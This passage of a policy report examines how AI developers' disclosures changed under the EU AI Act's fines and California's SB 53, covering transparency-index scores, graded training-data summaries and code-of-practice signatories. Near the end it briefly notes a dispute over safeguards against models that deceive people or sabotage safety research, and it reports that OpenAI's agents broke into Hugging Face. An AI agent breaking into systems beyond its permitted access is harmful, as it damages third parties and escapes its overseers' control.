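The day-care result is most relevant to small, predictable charges. Companies could treat South Korea's maximum fine of about $21,000, or New York's $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, as the price of not complying. But companies employ lawyers who already know the statutory maximum, so they learn less from a fine than the parents in Haifa did. AI developers don't yet know how much the Commission will charge in practice. If its first fine for a missing training summary is small and it takes no further action,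 other developers will treat that amount as the price of leaving the summary out. The Commission could reduce this risk by setting a deadline with the fine and saying what it would do if the developer missed it.

The platform cases are the closest match for documentation duties, because the Commission enforces both laws, partly against the same companies, and X's breaches concerned disclosure. These cases suggest that the Commission can get a large company to publish more, but that it may take a year or longer. The AI Office may have less leverage, since Article 101 probably doesn't allow periodic penalty payments.

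The environmental findings apply less directly to AI developers. Inspectors can measure the waste a mill discharges every day, but a developer may release only a few models a year, and if it never ran a test, inspectors have no result to check. Mills also knew when the regulator had fined a neighbouring mill. The AI Office has not named the recipients of its August requests, so other developers can learn little from them. Publishing its decisions would take almost no resources and could influence developers the Office has no time to investigate.

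The Gujarat audits are more relevant. Auditors there reported pollution just below the limit, and AI developers near 10^25 FLOP have a similar reason to report compute just below that threshold. Developers can also choose and pay the outside evaluators who test their models. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them centrally would be difficult because so few are qualified, but the AI Office could at least repeat some of their tests on open-weight models.

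All of these laws deal mainly with ongoing conduct. A mill can pollute less next month, and researchers can still use X's data if the company opens it a year late. The findings therefore apply better to an open-weight developer's paperwork and hosted services than to its decision to release a model, which it can't reverse.

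## What AI developers disclose since the rules took effect

For much of the AI Act's first year, the largest AI developers did not publish the training summary it requires. Most of them had published one by early August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine them. This is the best evidence so far that the threat of fines has changed what developers disclose. But the new summaries are mostly vague, and independent auditors have rated those from large companies mediocre or poor.

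### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest record of developers' disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 concern the resources that went into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use. For example, a company can earn points for disclosing the compute used in its final training run, its five largest public datasets, or incidents of misuse.

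| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six |

Results from different years are hard to compare because the method changed. In 2024, companies could disclose new information in the reports they submitted, and they did so for about 17 indicators on average. In 2025, the researchers replaced many indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

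Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, but in 2025 it no longer disclosed its compute. Training compute and training data were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed a compute threshold.

The index can't yet show how the AI Act has affected disclosure, because all the models it covered came out before the Act's duties began in August 2025. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists these models, which include Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. There does not appear to be a 2026 edition.

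### Open-weight and closed developers

The five open-weight developers in the 2025 index scored about 50 on average, compared with about 35 for the eight closed ones. But IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, account for the whole difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Open-weight developers also get some points almost automatically, because one indicator rewards releasing the weights and anyone can work out much of a model's architecture from the downloaded files.

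How much a company discloses seems to depend more on who its customers are than on whether it releases weights. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and Writer's model is closed. The four business-focused companies scored about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources used to build a model. A bank that buys a model has reasons to ask where the training data came from, but few users of a free chatbot will ask. However, four companies are a small sample, and IBM may care more about transparency than its rivals.

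### The first year of training summaries

The training summary is a better test of the AI Act because the requirement applied for a year before the Commission could fine developers for breaching it. Developers have to fill in a six-page template from the AI Office. They describe the public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data they used, and how they handled illegal content and copyright holders' opt-outs from training.

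Even a complete summary need not give the exact size of a dataset. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the template for accepting broad ranges instead of the precise figures the group had wanted.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI and Google included only very brief descriptions of their data in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025).

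The four summaries they found came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-generation company Bria AI. They also assessed a similar document that Microsoft published for its Phi-4 model.

Blankvoort and colleagues graded each document with up to 242 checks, such as whether it gave the developer's name. A document scored 1, 0.5 or 0 on each check, and important checks carried more weight. The checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produced a transparency score, and those on accessibility and comprehension produced a usefulness score. The Swiss summary, for the Apertus models, got 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's got 33% and 25%. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

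These grades don't measure legal compliance. The auditors counted optional fields as mandatory, so a developer could meet its legal duty and still get a C. They also had no access to most developers' data, so a high grade doesn't prove that a summary is true. Bria did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little information. A developer that builds on someone else's open weights, as SpeakLeash did with a Mistral model, may not know what data the original model was trained on.

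### Summaries since the summer of 2026

By mid-2026, shortly before fines became possible, Maynard's dataset of the summaries covered 11 models from seven developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined the list, but Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not. Those three had published summaries by 7 August, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, continues the audit that Blankvoort and colleagues began.

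The lab found 39 summaries in August, but many lacked details that copyright holders would need. No developer named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template calls for them. Most said they had used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't specify which version. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, without saying whether it did.

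By the start of December, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries. The lab had assessed 64 of them, and the table shows the range of grades for some of those.

| Developers | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Public and non-profit projects: Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, SpeakLeash, Poland's digital ministry | B+ to A | C+ to A+ |
| European companies: Pleias, Aleph Alpha, Domyn, Black Forest Labs, Fastweb, Mistral | C to A+ | C to A+ |
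| Large American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | D to C+ | F to C+ |
| Chinese companies: ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent | D+ to C+ | D to C |

The share of models with a summary changed little between August and December, although the number of summaries doubled. In August the lab had found summaries for 39 models and judged that 20 others needed one, so about 66% had a summary. In December the figures were 80 and 46, or about 63%. Some of the additional summaries weren't due yet, such as Microsoft's for Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023 and don't need one until August 2027.

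Disclosure changed the most among Chinese developers. In August, the lab had found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. By December, it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The lab doesn't list Moonshot or Alibaba among the developers with summaries or among those missing them. It describes its list of 46 missing summaries as preliminary, and the true number is probably higher.

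Releasing a model's weights seems to make little difference to how well its developer describes the training data. Google's summaries for the open-weight Gemma 4 and the closed Gemini 3 Pro both got a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. The summary for DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight model, got a D+ on both measures, and the lab found no summary for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The best summaries mostly came from small developers that had made openness part of their purpose.

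A good record of voluntary disclosure doesn't guarantee a summary either. The lab found no summaries for four of IBM's Granite models, although IBM scored 95 on the transparency index. It also found none for the models of Writer, another of the index's top three companies. Summaries can be hard to find, so the lab may have missed some.

### Signing the code of practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. TechInformed counted at least 25. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the main Chinese developers have signed none of it.

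Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required. xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. The Chinese developers don't appear to have explained their decision publicly.

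Penalties may have influenced some of the developers who signed the EU code of practice. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Signing the code is a poor predictor of whether a company has published its training summaries. Meta refused to sign but has published three, while the AI Accountability Lab found none from IBM, Writer, ServiceNow or Almawave, which all signed. Signatories scored slightly higher on the 2025 transparency index, but the code was only a few months old, so they were probably more transparent before they signed.

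### Safety frameworks in California

The biggest companies already had safety frameworks when California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the law mainly made existing promises enforceable. Anthropic published a separate framework for the law in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This separation limits which of its promises the state can enforce.

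The first public dispute over one of these frameworks came within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which chief executive Sam Altman described as the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against models that deceive people or sabotage safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

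OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it hadn't found this ability in its tests. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed.

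OpenAI explained its interpretation in a report released with the model, so outsiders could not question it beforehand. The Midas Project could still complain afterwards because the framework was public, but the dispute may encourage other companies to write vaguer frameworks.

In August 2026 OpenAI called on California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against the year before. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought a stronger law might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier.

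### Other influences on disclosure

Copyright lawsuits give developers a strong reason to keep their training summaries vague. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about pirated books. A developer with turnover below $50 billion could lose more in a similar settlement than through the AI Act's maximum fine, which is 3% of turnover. A vague summary makes a fine less likely without giving copyright holders much evidence. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

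*How to train your GPAI model*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that developers have become more reluctant to disclose their training data as competition in AI has intensified.

Security is a better reason for withholding some facts than others. Wan and colleagues give companies credit for disclosing how they protect their model weights from theft, but a very detailed answer could help a thief. That risk doesn't justify withholding the names of websites a company has crawled.

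How companies release their models also affects disclosure. Mistral's score on the transparency index fell by 37 points between 2024 and 2025, more than any other company's. The index covered the open-weight Mistral 7B in 2024 but Mistral Medium 3, a closed model, in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points while it was still releasing Llama's weights, so closing a model can't explain every decline.

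Developers have moved both toward and away from open weights. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 after years of releasing only closed language models. Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private when it launched the model in 2026. Mozilla wrote in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights over the summer.

The AI Act's fines are unlikely to have caused Meta's move to closed models. Llama's licences did not meet the Act's conditions for open-source models, so Meta had no exemption to lose by closing its models. More plausibly, Meta wanted to charge for them or keep their design from rivals.

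### Before and after fines became possible

| Period | Legal position in the EU | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | No duty to publish a summary | Transparency index averages of 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024 |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | A duty, but no fines | Four summaries in January, none from the six best-known developers |
| Since 2 August 2026 | Fines possible | 39 summaries on 7 August and 80 by early December, with many still missing |

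The timing suggests that the prospect of enforcement mattered. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as "very cooperative", so developers had little to fear from being late. All six developers that Blankvoort and colleagues had checked published their first summaries between January and 7 August. Small open projects had published theirs without waiting for the deadline, so the threat of fines probably mattered most to large companies that would otherwise have delayed.

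But other explanations are possible. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required, and they might have published by the summer anyway. The Commission's powers to fine developers and to demand information from them took effect on the same day, so it's impossible to tell from the timing which one developers were responding to. Journalists and researchers were also drawing attention to the missing summaries.

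Fines have been possible for only four months, which is too short a time to conclude much more. The Chinese summaries may be a response to the AI Office's August requests for information, but the Office hasn't said which companies received those requests.

The summaries have become more common but not much more detailed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, yet the model's summary got the same grades as the one for GPT-5.5, a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's summary for Claude Haiku 5.5 got a C+ for transparency, up from a C for its earlier models, but its usefulness grade was still a D+. The Commission hasn't publicly ruled that any summary is too vague, so developers don't yet know how much detail they need to avoid a fine.
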